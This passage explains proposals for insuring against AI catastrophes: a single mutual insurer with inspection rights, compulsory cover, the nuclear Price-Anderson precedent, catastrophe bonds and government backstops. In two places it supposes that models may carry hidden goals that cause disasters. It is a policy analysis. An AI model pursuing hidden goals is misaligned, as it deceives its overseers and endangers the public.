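Trout thinks the best insurer for AI catastrophes would be a single specialised company, ideally a mutual, that covers a few major developers. Because it would have no competitors, developers could not avoid a strict inspection by choosing a more lenient insurer, as cyber insurance customers could. It would also insure the companies that train the models, so it could make access to the weights and training data a condition of cover.

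A mutual could pay for research that no member would fund alone. Suppose a better test for hidden goals costs $60 million to develop and would save each of three developers $30 million. None would pay for it separately, but together they would save $90 million. The members would also have reason to watch one another, since a disaster caused by one could turn the public against all of them.

Trout does not expect such a mutual to form without government intervention. He proposes requiring developers to insure against catastrophes and barring them from meeting the requirement through an insurer they alone own. He warns that a broad requirement that also covers routine losses and lets companies choose limited cover could reproduce the weaknesses of the cyber insurance market.

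The nuclear precedent applies less well to AI developers because they compete for the same customers, and a thorough inspection would reveal how they train their models. A utility that sold electricity in its own region lost little by showing its control room to another utility. AI developers might prefer superficial inspections, and as the mutual's owners they would have influence over how thorough the inspections were. Independent inspectors could protect trade secrets, but then the members would learn less from one another.

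AI also has few developers to share a loss. Under the Price-Anderson Act, which governs US nuclear liability, the industry jointly covers about $13 billion after ordinary insurance runs out. The US has more than 90 reactors, so that is less than $145 million per reactor. Three AI developers would each owe more than $4 billion for the same cover.

### Catastrophe bonds and government backstops

Catastrophe bonds could bring in money from investors outside the insurance industry. An insurer might raise $1 billion, place it in a trust and pay the investors a high interest rate. If an AI disaster then caused more than $20 billion in damage, the insurer would keep the money and use it to pay claims. Because the money is already in the trust, policyholders would not depend on the investors' ability to pay. The contract can define the disaster by its size, so nobody would need to prove that a hidden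 goal had caused it.

Some supporters also hope that the bonds' prices would reveal what investors know about the risk. If investors accepted less interest on a bond tied to one developer's models than on a bond tied to another's, they would be publicly judging the first developer's models safer. But investors know much less than developers do, so a high interest rate might reflect investors' ignorance more than the danger. Somebody would also still have to assess the models before the bonds could be sold. Trout and colleagues report that catastrophe bonds make up only about 0.5 percent of the cyber insurance market.

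Perhaps only a government has enough money to cover the largest disasters. A government backstop pays for losses above a set amount, which lets private insurers cover the losses below it without risking bankruptcy. Under the Price-Anderson Act, ordinary insurers cover roughly the first $500 million, the nuclear industry covers the next $13 billion, and the government may have to deal with the rest. AI developers could pay the government a fee, meet security requirements and disclose more about their models in exchange for a similar backstop. The government could also share summary results from its classified tests with insurers, who could not run those tests themselves.

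A backstop may also make developers less careful, because taxpayers would bear the worst losses. The US created one for terrorism insurance when insurers withdrew from that market after the attacks of 11 September 2001. Trout and colleagues describe it as a straight subsidy and cite evidence that it led to moral hazard. But they point out that governments tend to rescue important industries and disaster victims even when they have not promised to. If developers already expect a rescue, an explicit backstop at least lets the government charge for it. The government would have to set that charge without any record of AI catastrophes, and if the charge was too low, developers could have less reason to be careful than they do now.
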